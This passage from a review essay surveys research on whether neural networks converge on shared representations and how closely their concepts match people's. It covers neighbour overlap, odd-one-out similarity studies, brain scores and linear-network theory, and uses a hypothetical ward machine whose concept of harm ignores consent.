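You and colleagues then made distances count. They scaled each model's distances to a common standard and gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1:

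w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 0.50 long in one model and 0.55 in the other, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. Averaged over all pairs of models, nearest-neighbour overlap kept 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01. The figures for the tree were almost the same.

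The strictest tests count a difference of 10% as no agreement, so two nurses might well fail them too. But You and colleagues also found that agreement rose less with capability as the test became stricter, which is better evidence that distances aren't converging.

Both papers find growing agreement between networks about which items are near each other, and little or none about exact distances. You et al. object only to calling this agreement "local", and their evidence for global agreement comes from one type of tree.

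### How fine the agreement is

With 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this is too coarse to show real convergence. With few pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be another car simply because nothing closer is available, and the language model will pick that car's caption too. With millions more, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are sensible.

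Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding pictures and captions while still comparing each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10). Overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. Larger sets don't always give such low overlap, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on them. When k was always 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues think this is the only kind of agreement that Gröger and colleagues found, and that calling it local is misleading. You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, so the objection also applies to their neighbour comparisons and probably to their trees.

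Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but made little difference beyond 100 to 250 words. With captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this agreement was 83 to 92% as high as the agreement among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% as high when measured by the rank correlation of all the distances. CKA's higher figure mostly reflects a few broad differences between the pictures, such as those between kinds of object.

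These CKA scores were also calibrated, and they are compatible with the result from Gröger and colleagues, who found that calibration mostly removes the tendency for agreement in overall geometry to rise with capability. Agreement can be fairly high without rising as models become more capable.

It is less clear that vision and language models are still converging. Koepke and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured the language models' ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the original trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to predicting text. They used only DINOv2 as the vision model, which may have limited how high the agreement could go, though all four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result.

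The nurse and the machine differ only over consent, and a test based on the nearest 1% of a small set could easily miss this difference.

### World models and a theory of convergence

The same question arises for world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action and can use these predictions to plan. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied world models with two parts. An encoder turned images into vectors, and a predictor, trained separately for each of five simulated tasks, predicted the next vector from earlier ones and an action. The predictors all had the same design, but there were four types of encoder. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE were transformers, the design behind most current language models, while ResNet was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

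Li and colleagues measured how much each predictor's neighbours overlapped during training with those of the predictor that planned best, which was built on a small DINOv2 encoder. The predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it, but the one built on ResNet remained very different. The predictors did not simply inherit this similarity from their encoders, since they were usually less alike than the encoders after the first pass through the training data and then became more alike. But the similarity scores did not keep rising in longer runs of up to 50 passes.

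ResNet's low similarity score could come from its design or from its poor performance. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among capable networks, and the ResNet model succeeded at planning only 26% of the time in an object-pushing task, compared with 68 to 90% for the other models. In a simple maze, however, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the models with larger DINOv2 encoders, and its similarity score was still the lowest. This suggests that design matters, although the evidence comes from only one task and one convolutional network.

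Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together, using the first three layers of one and the last three of another. A hybrid of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% in a harder task involving a wall, while the original models succeeded 100% of the time in the maze and 86 to 90% in the wall task. But hybrids whose first layers came from MAE almost always failed the wall task, although MAE alone succeeded more than half the time. So models can have increasingly similar neighbours without having interchangeable layers.

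Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether there is a mathematical reason to expect shared structure. A transducer is an abstract machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and may move to another state. For example, a transducer with two states might alternate between the outputs 0 and 1 while the action is "continue", but remain in its current state when the action is "stay". A machine with four states can behave the same way, and merging its redundant states gives the two-state machine. If every machine with a given behaviour reduced to the same smallest machine, networks that modelled the same environment would share an underlying structure.

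Networks that learn from different samples will behave similarly but not identically, so Cifuentes allows for small errors. Transducers in general don't always converge, even approximately, because some simple behaviours have several implementations that we can't map onto one another. There is a convergence result for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose steps are matrix multiplications. If a behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest linear transducers for all sufficiently similar behaviours map onto its own smallest one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes proves something similar for predictive transducers, whose hidden states contain no more information about the future than the history of actions and outputs does.

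This theory supports only part of the Platonic hypothesis. The smallest linear machine is unique only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances can differ even between two perfect copies. The theory also applies to real networks only if they contain machines of these kinds. Experiments have found some signs of predictive ones, but none has yet found linear ones. The theorems compare systems with nearly the same actions and outputs, so they don't apply directly to the nurse and the machine, which do and observe very different things.

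### One world, human data or shared design

If networks do come to share some coarse structure, Huh and colleagues attribute this to the world that all of them model. But the networks also share human data, and often a design, which could also explain the similarity. The table shows how these explanations differ in whether they lead us to expect a mind that never learned from human text to resemble a language model.

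| Explanation | A transformer trained only on a submarine's sonar | The brain of a wild animal |
|---|---|---|
| They model the same world | Yes | Yes |
| They learned from data that people made | No | No |
| They have the same design | Yes | No |

The strongest evidence that convergence comes from a shared world is that models trained only on images develop structure similar to that of models trained only on text. Shared text can't explain this, but people tend to photograph and write about the same things, so the training data still overlaps in subject matter. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain broad agreement about categories. In Huh and colleagues' test, the images and text matched even more closely because the text consisted of captions for those images.

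The idealised proof doesn't settle this either. According to *Reality and Practice*, the endpoint the proof identifies is a statistic about which observations occur together in the distribution that produced the data, so the Platonic interpretation does not follow. Suppose several networks learn from a hospital's incident reports. If staff write about an injury mainly when they worry about a lawsuit, every network might put HARM close to LIABILITY. The networks would agree because of what the staff chose to write down, even if most injuries on the ward never led to a complaint.

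Shared design is just as hard to rule out as a cause of convergence. All 12 language models and 17 vision models in the 204 pairs were transformers, and so were the encoders that converged in Li and colleagues' study. But Huh and colleagues found similarities among strong vision models of varied designs. They also list the habits of AI researchers as a possible cause, since researchers often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that run well on the available chips. Language models agree with each other far more than with vision models. In Koepke and colleagues' study, six language models ordered pictures within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But these models read the same captions, had probably learned from much of the same text and were similar in design, so we can't tell which of these mattered most.

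In each of these studies, the networks being compared share a design, data that people made or chose, or both. The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to an exception because its predictors learned from simulated tasks, but its encoders had already learned from images that people collected.

The explanation least favorable to the hypothesis, that similarity comes from human data, may be the most reassuring one for the ward's machine, which learned from readings and text. If it is right, the machine may have picked up the distinction between permitted and unpermitted incisions because people write about it. We should then expect less similarity in a machine that learned mainly by trial and error in a simulator. Even if networks become similar mainly because they learn about the same world, that may not be enough to give them a similar concept of HARM. A system could predict every fall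 and every infection without distinguishing operations that a patient agreed to from those that a patient refused, unless its predictions or tasks depended on the difference.

### Convergence and content

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations become alike but calls the Platonic claim that they converge on reality unmotivated. One of its objections is that representations can only converge on something of the same kind, and whatever plays the part of Plato's ideal forms would not be a representation.

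Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more general objection that applies even if the convergence is real. Suppose a state in a network becomes active when a picture shows a dog, and occasionally when it shows a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse is a mistake. But the state could represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and then there is no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The causes of the state can't settle which it represents, since both dogs and badly lit horses cause it. Finding a matching state in a second network doesn't help, because the same question arises about that one.

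Landau and Keren think Gröger and colleagues' correction makes the worry concrete, since it shows that larger models have more opportunities for accidental agreement. But the correction deals with accidental similarity between two networks, whereas the disjunction problem is about what a state stands for. Calibration could therefore remove every accidental similarity without affecting the disjunction problem.

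Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie a state's content to its function in the system. In the classical versions, a state gets its function from evolution. Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of an exact copy of a person created by a lightning strike in a swamp, is a problem for these versions. He has no evolutionary history, so his states would have no content, although he is physically identical to the original. Language models didn't evolve either. Landau and Keren prefer Shea's later view, on which functions can also come from learning and design. On this view, Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but would gain it as he interacted with the world and learned from success and failure.

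On this view, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend asking what a network's activations do in particular tasks. They point to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace which components of a network cause which behaviour. To find out whether a state of the ward's machine is about injuries or lawsuits, we could test whether the state makes the machine withhold a dose that would hurt a patient when nobody could sue. We would learn little from finding the same state in ten other networks.

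## How closely models' concepts match people's

Neural networks could resemble one another without resembling people. To compare networks with people, researchers ask both to judge how alike various things are and see how well the answers match. A score means little on its own, because people don't match each other perfectly either. If two nurses' concepts of harm matched with a score of only 0.6, we couldn't fault a network for scoring 0.6 against a nurse.

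### How much people's concepts differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of an ordinary concept that exist in the population. The team included Piantadosi, who, together with Hill, has argued that meaning lies in the relations among internal states. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person a target, either one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. People given FINCH saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and picked the animal in each pair that was more like a finch. Each pair came up twice, which let the researchers tell stable opinions from careless answers.

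People asked the same question twice gave the same answer in 88% of cases. Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between different people at 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%. These agreement figures are hard to interpret because, with two options, even random answers match half the time, and the average agreement over all pairs of people can't fall much below half, however opinion divides. So 33% can't be the plain share of matching answers, and may have been corrected for chance.

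The main analysis sorts the people who had the same target into groups that answered alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. It starts with a bias towards few groups, which the answers can outweigh. If ten people form groups of seven and three, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of starting a new group before anyone looks at the answers. If only two people take part, the odds that they belong together start out even. The researchers set the expected agreement within a group at 88%, the rate at which people agreed with themselves. Each matching answer then multiplies the odds by about 1.76, and each mismatch multiplies them by about 0.24, so the two people end up in one group if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions.

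With up to 100 people per target, the method found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more versions exist outside the sample, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species they haven't yet seen. In its basic form, which they refined, it is

estimated total = S + (n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Many groups with a single member suggest that more are still to be found. For example, if 100 people form eight groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the formula adds about four groups, for a total of 12. Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty measurably different versions exist even for common nouns. By their estimate, the chance that two random people share a version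 was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

Fodor could reply that everyone in the study has the same concept FINCH, and that people differ only in their beliefs about finches or in what they attend to when they compare animals. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of similarity depend on the respect in which people compare things. In a second experiment, they therefore asked 1,000 other people yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", using adjectives that earlier volunteers had listed. They found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, much as before. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. The researchers note that people may have differed over what "graceful" means. The second experiment makes it less likely that the groups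 resulted from how the first experiment asked its questions, but it doesn't solve Quine's problem of separating meaning from belief.

Participants fell into groups, so the results don't support extreme holism, under which each person would have their own version of the concept FINCH. But the questions were coarse, and the researchers expect that more questions, especially about borderline cases, would reveal more variation.

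The participants also guessed how many people in 100 would agree with each of their answers. They usually guessed about two-thirds, whatever the true figure, even when almost nobody agreed with them. Nurses on one ward may similarly overestimate how far they share a concept of harm, and may be just as confident that they share it with a machine that uses the word as they do.

### Odd one out

Several comparisons of people with AI models use the odd-one-out task, which involves picking the item least like the other two in a set of three. The third item sets the context for comparing the other two. Someone might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, since both are food, but not if the third item is wine. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the first part of the best-known set of human answers, which were given to photographs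 of 1,854 kinds of object.

The set has since grown to 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. That is only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers have to estimate the rest.

People often disagree about the odd one out, which limits how well anyone can predict their answers. If 70% of people choose the table in some triplet, the best prediction is "table", which is wrong for the other 30%. The noise ceiling is the highest score possible given this disagreement. For these objects it is about 67 to 69%, depending on the data, while random guessing would score 33.3%.

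Researchers also want to know which properties lie behind the choices. One method gives each object a short list of numbers, one for each of several dimensions, with no negative numbers and as many zeros as possible. It measures how similar objects i and j are by the inner product of their lists, written i·j. The probability that people treat objects i and j as the similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is then

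P(i, j) = exp(i·j) / (exp(i·j) + exp(i·k) + exp(j·k))

A computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them until these probabilities fit the recorded answers. Nobody decides in advance what the dimensions represent. Afterwards, people label each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on it, using labels such as "food" or "made of metal".

Suppose there are three dimensions, for food, drink and furniture. With invented numbers, TOMATO is (1.5, 0, 0), MILK is (1.5, 1.5, 0), WINE is (1, 2, 0) and TABLE is (0, 0, 2). The formula gives these probabilities for each pair:

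| Triplet | Tomato and milk | Tomato and the third item | Milk and the third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, milk, table | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| Tomato, milk, wine | 9% | 4% | 87% |
| Tomato, milk, wine, without the drink dimension | 51% | 24% | 24% |

The last row shows how to find which dimension mattered most to a choice. Removing the drink dimension cuts the probability of pairing milk with wine from 87% to 24%. Removing the food dimension instead would raise it only to 91%. So the choice depended mainly on the drink dimension.

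### The properties that people and models compare

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the 4.7 million triplets to two AI systems, both now old. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers extracted 66 dimensions from each system's answers, to match the number that earlier work had extracted from people's answers.

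Of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. At a looser threshold of 0.2, people and both systems shared 38 dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport. A simple classifier that used only GPT-3.5's dimensions put objects into the right one of 18 categories 83% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemini's dimensions and 87% for people's.

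People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that GPT-3.5 lacked. In one triplet, people chose by the colour red, while the language model chose by whether things were protective. The systems drew finer distinctions than people did between kinds of thing, such as wild animals and livestock. People also used more dimensions for each object. Du and colleagues needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to predict people's choices nearly as well as the full set did, but only 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5.

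*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite bias in VGG-16, a network that had learned only from pictures. VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014 that neuroscientists often use as a model of human vision. It can't answer questions, so the researchers worked out its choices from its activations for 24,102 photographs of the same objects. In each triplet, they counted the two images with the largest inner product as the similar pair. They did this for 20 million triplets and extracted 70 dimensions.

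Two experts then labelled every dimension as mainly visual, mainly about meaning, or mixed. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were mostly visual or mixed. Four other networks the experts rated also relied more on visual properties than people do. The overall correlation between the network's similarities and people's was 0.55.

Mahner and colleagues found that some dimensions that seemed to match between people and the network did so only in part. Both had a dimension that looked like "animal", but some pictures of animals scored high on the human dimension and very low on the network's, while pictures of cages and mesh scored high on the network's. People's dimension for stringy things matched strings, while the network's also covered other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved. Someone who looked only at the top few pictures for each dimension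 would have concluded that people and the network shared both concepts.

Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time, as in the tomato example, for 10 million triplets. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. Dujmović and colleagues had built systems that matched for the wrong reasons, and Mahner and colleagues found such matches between people and a widely used network. The nurse and the machine could likewise pick the same incident as the least harmful of three, the nurse because the patient had agreed to it and the machine because the wound was small.

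### Newer models and the right yardstick

Newer systems learn from both text and pictures. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers on 453,642 triplets with those of three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes images and text. The table shows the share of triplets on which the model made the same choice as a person.

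| Model size | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training on people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion weights | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion weights | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The noise ceiling is 68.7%, and even the best scores are more than 11 points below it. This gap doesn't show that the models are less like people than people are like each other, because the ceiling is the score of someone who always gives the most popular answer, and an ordinary person doesn't do that.

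If the 68.7% ceiling is the average share of people who pick the most popular answer, two people agree on somewhere between 52% and 69% of triplets. The low figure assumes that the share is 68.7% in every triplet and that the other answers split evenly between the remaining two items (0.687² + 2 × 0.156²). The high figure assumes that people are unanimous on about half the triplets and guess at random on the rest. A model that reasons first and scores 55% could therefore be about as close to a given person as a second person would be, or much further away. To tell which, researchers would have to report how often people agree with one another, which is the comparison that matters for the nurse and the machine.

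There is other evidence that the models miss something most people have in common. Du and colleagues report that the 66 dimensions researchers extracted from people's answers correctly predicted further human answers 64.1% of the time. With just 66 numbers per object, those dimensions predict people's answers better than Qwen3-VL does after training on people's choices.

E and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on reasoning as well as human choices. For each triplet, they found the dimension that had most influenced the human choice and had a language model write a line of reasoning based on it. This training improved results by 1 to 5 points over reasoning alone. Telling the smallest model which dimension to use, without any training, lowered its score from 53.4% to 49.0%.

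E and colleagues also describe earlier work by Muttenthaler and others, which found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's judgements. Its training data and objective had a much larger effect. Muttenthaler's group later developed AligNet, which trains vision models on human similarity judgements. E and colleagues report that this gives the models a hierarchy of concepts like people's.

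### Different answers from the same model

Qwen3-VL's scores differ so much between the first two columns of the table that it's hard to say which answers show its concepts. The largest version does little better than chance when it answers immediately but does better than the smaller versions when it reasons first, even though its weights are the same in both cases.

Du and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they measured similarity among 48 objects in open models. They asked each model to pick the odd one out, and they also measured the distances between its activations. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55 in Llama 3.1, a language model, and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. The similarities from Qwen2-VL's choices were much closer to people's (0.70) than those from its activations (0.42). So a researcher who compared the ward's machine with the nurse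 could report a good match or a mediocre one, depending on whether they used the machine's answers or its internal states. Du and colleagues took the image activations from the last layer of Qwen2-VL's visual component, and activations from elsewhere might have agreed better with its choices.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how people and language models arrange concepts from three tasks: listing features, comparing triplets and rating pairs. The main contrast was that people's arrangement stayed much the same across tasks, while the models' arrangement changed with the task. The models still did quite well on each task separately. Distances based on a model's feature lists, for example, accounted for 78 to 89% of the variation in the human distances. These were models from 2023, but the gap between Qwen3-VL's quick and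 reasoned answers suggests that the problem has not gone away.

This difference matters for role-based theories. If HARM is a pattern of uses within one mind, a system whose pattern changes with how someone asks has either a more complicated concept than the nurse's or no settled concept. People vary too, but Marti's participants gave the same answer 88% of the time when a question was repeated. When Du and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same triplets repeatedly, they estimated from its consistency that no one could predict more than 65% of its choices. That is slightly below the ceiling for people, although the human figure comes from many individuals and GPT-3.5's comes from one system answering repeatedly. The two human studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

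### Feelings, senses and movement

Photographs of objects leave out most of what people talk about. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered about 4,442 words, including abstract ones such as "justice". They used two large sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. The ratings cover 18 properties in three groups:

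- seven that don't directly mention the senses or movement, such as how good or bad the word's meaning is (its valence), how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine
- six for the senses, such as how far people experience the thing by touch, by smell or through sensations inside the body
- five for movement, such as how far people experience it through actions of the hands or legs

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words with the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

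Xu and colleagues used the right standard for judging whether a model shares people's concepts, which is how well people agree with each other. For each property, they calculated how well each person's ratings agreed with every other person's, and how well the model's agreed with each person's. The table shows the number of properties on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

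| Model | Feelings, size and other general properties (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Models' concepts match people's well on general properties, less well on sensory properties and least well on properties related to movement. This pattern held when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was. They also used all the properties in each group together to compare the distances between words, and the distances based on general properties were again closest to people's.

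GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did mainly on properties strongly connected to vision, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's advantage over PaLM. Xu and colleagues, who call their analysis a pilot, suggest that learning from images could explain this, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

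The results for sensations inside the body matter for HARM because pain is one of them. On that property, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with an average gap of 0.11 standard deviations. The gap for the other three models was between 1.8 and 4.1, so a machine like them would seriously misjudge which words people connect with bodily feelings. The GPT-4 result is more surprising because GPT-4, like GPT-3.5, has no body. Either text and images contain enough information to reproduce people's ratings, or ratings are a poor measure of what feeling pain adds to a concept.

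On valence, by contrast, all four models agreed with individual people about how good or bad words are more closely than people agreed with each other. This probably doesn't mean that models know better than people what is bad, because a model can get this result by giving ratings close to the average. Each person's ratings contain quirks that other people's don't share, so a near-average rating will agree with each person better than people agree with each other.

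### Models and brains

Brain scans avoid some of the problems with ratings, because people in the scanner don't have to choose a number or compare three things at once. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies from 2023 to 2025 that compared language models with fMRI scans. In 22 of them, researchers trained a linear mapping to predict the response at each place in the brain from the model's activations for the same text, speech or pictures. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the model's brain score.

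A brain score is a weaker test of similar concepts than comparing distances, because the mapping can stretch, shrink or ignore any direction in the model's activation space. If the nurse's brain distinguished permitted from forbidden incisions strongly, and the machine did so only along one faint direction, the mapping could amplify that direction and produce a high score. The score would show that the machine contains the information, even if the distinction hardly affected which cases the machine treated as alike.

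Du and colleagues' results show that the method of comparison can make a large difference. They scored how well each system's 66 dimensions matched brain scans of people looking at pictures, and compared that with the score for dimensions derived from people's own answers. When they compared distances, GPT-3.5 reached about 60% of the human score and Gemini about 85%. When they trained a mapping between the dimensions and the scans, GPT-3.5 reached 90% and Gemini nearly matched the human score.

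López-Cardona and colleagues used the 25 studies to test whether networks become more like brains as they improve, which the Platonic hypothesis predicts. Several studies found that larger models had higher brain scores. But when Lin and co-workers allowed for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A wider model gives the mapping more numbers to fit the brain data with, much as wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already scored almost as high as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues took the evidence as support for the hypothesis, but noted that size and accuracy don't fully explain the scores. Lin's result seems to justify a more cautious conclusion.

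The review also covers instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. One study of 25 models found that it raised brain scores by an average of 6%, while another found no significant benefit among models of the same size. Developers use instruction tuning to make models do what people want, but these conflicting results suggest that training a model to behave better doesn't necessarily make its internal states more like ours.

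E and colleagues found that training Qwen3-VL on people's choices also brought its distances closer to those in the brains of four people. The paper's brain maps replace every decrease in this match with a value near zero, because the researchers considered the decreases tiny and due to noise, so the maps don't show whether the match got worse anywhere.

### The concepts in goals

The odd-one-out studies used objects that people can photograph, so they didn't include HARM or CONSENT. Of the 66 human dimensions, the closest to these concepts are a few such as "valuable" and "weapon-related". E and colleagues point out that the dimensions mostly describe objects, and that having a few abstract ones doesn't mean they cover abstract thought. A good match on tomatoes and tables shows that a model and a person can arrange some concepts alike. Whether this carries over to HARM depends on whether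 a model learns the two kinds of concept in similar ways. Xu's results suggest that a model might do better with HARM in one respect, since models matched people best on properties such as good and bad, and worse in another, since harm often involves pain.

In Marti's study, the results for politicians are a better guide to contested concepts than the results for animals. People's concepts of politicians fell into more groups, and two randomly chosen people were less likely to have the same concept of a politician. If concepts of HARM vary more like concepts of politicians than concepts of finches, nurses will differ over HARM more than they differ over birds, and a model may have no single human concept to match.

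In a study covered by López-Cardona and colleagues' review, Meek and others further trained three text models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) either on ETHICS, a set of moral questions, or on brain scans of people making moral judgements. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' answers or how well their activations predicted the scans. The models are small by today's standards, and the result concerns only the effect of further training, so it doesn't show how close their moral concepts were to people's beforehand.

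Agreement about what is good or bad would in any case be a weak test for the ward. The nurse and the machine would both rate "harm" as very bad and "healing" as very good, and their difference over surgery would not show up. An odd-one-out test could reveal it if researchers used short descriptions of incidents instead of photographs. One triplet might be:

- a surgeon removes a patient's appendix with the patient's consent
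- a surgeon removes a patient's appendix after the patient has refused
- a nurse gives a patient a cup of tea

If asked which incident is least like the others in terms of harm, the nurse would probably choose the operation that the patient refused, since the other two are harmless. The machine would choose the tea, because it counts every incision as a harm. With enough triplets of this kind, the methods of Du and Mahner could show whether consent is one of the machine's dimensions, and how much it affects the machine's choices compared with the nurse's. Researchers would first need to give the same triplets to many nurses, because some may choose the tea.

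## Whether shared representations are put to the same use

Fodor and Lepore give the example of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. In a bigger brain, the same activity might not cause flight, even if it kept its position among the old neurons' other states. They meant this as an objection to Churchland, but anyone who thinks a concept's content is its role should agree, because that role includes the concept's effects on behaviour.

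The distances between a system's states reflect how it sorts its inputs, but not what it does next. Suppose the nurse and the machine sort incidents in exactly the same way, but the nurse's state for harm leads to a call for help while the machine's only adds a line to a log. Their concepts then share only part of a role.

### Same outputs, different arrangements

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that what a network computes can vary separately from how it arranges its internal states. They studied very simple networks, which multiply an input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get a hidden state h, and multiply h by a second table, W₂, to get the output:

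output = W₂h = W₂W₁x

If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, Q⁻¹ and Q cancel and every output stays the same. But each hidden state changes from h to Qh, and Q can stretch the space, which changes the distances between hidden states.

The table shows three invented networks that each control an alarm on the ward. Each has two hidden units.

| Network | State for a fall | State for an overdose | State for a cup of tea | Level of the alarm |
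|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | The sum of the two units |
| Stretched | (1, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 0) | The first unit plus a tenth of the second |
| Reversed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Minus the sum of the two units |

The original and stretched networks both set the alarm to 1 for the fall and the overdose and to 0 for the tea, but the distance correlation between the two networks is only 0.50. The reversed network has the same hidden states as the original, so their distance correlation is 1, yet the reversed network turns the alarm down in both emergencies. A researcher who compared only distances would pick the reversed network as the better match for the original.

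Braun and colleagues took this freedom to an extreme. They gave a network the task of placing items in a hierarchy of categories, and found weights that solved it as well as possible while the hidden states, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They also rearranged the activations of a more realistic network, which reads handwritten digits, into a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

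The freedom mostly disappears in networks that can tolerate small random changes to their weights. The extra error from such changes grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations plus the sum of the squared weights in W₂. This total is 4 for the original alarm network and about 102 for the stretched one. Giving the fall and the overdose the same hidden state would minimize the total, since the alarm treats them alike. In networks that minimize the total, the training data completely determine how similar the hidden states are. Tolerating noisy inputs and doing well on new data don't remove the freedom, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

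So a high similarity score is better evidence of a shared function if training favours networks that tolerate changes to their weights. Braun and colleagues think it may, but they made no assumptions about how networks learn. They proved their result only for two-layer linear networks and used simulations for the others. Even among the most tolerant networks, distances between hidden states can't distinguish the original alarm from the reversed one, because changing the sign of every output leaves the best arrangement of the hidden states unchanged.

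### Models that read alike and answer differently

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) examines how far language models with similar representations differ in function. The study used 16 models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model answered 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The researchers recorded the activations in every layer at the end of each problem, before the model wrote its answer. They compared models using CKA, which scores shared overall geometry from 0 to 1. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

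The study split each model's layers at a decision point, the first layer whose activations let a probe (a simple classifier) predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Problems counted as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved them and easy if at least ten did.

| What they compared | CKA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of processing | Before the decision: 0.875 | After the decision: 0.274 |
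| Difficulty, all subjects | Hard problems: 0.897 | Easy problems: 0.830 |
| Difficulty, mathematics only | Hard problems: 0.76 | Easy problems: 0.89 |
| Training | Untrained models: 0.864 | Trained models: 0.612 |

Usama and Chang think the gap between the stages shows that models process a problem in similar ways but produce their answers in different ways. The gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. The nurse's and the machine's states could likewise match while they read a patient's notes and then differ as they decide what to do. But the drop to 0.274 needs checking, because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for the models' deep layers and doesn't reconcile the two figures.

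The results on difficulty are surprising under the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that converge on a model of reality should agree most where that model works. Usama and Chang suggest that the explanation lies in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word contributes to a model's current state. On hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly, and networks that blend all the words together may end up in similar states whatever they have learned. They suggest that mathematics is different because it has few correct procedures, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test.

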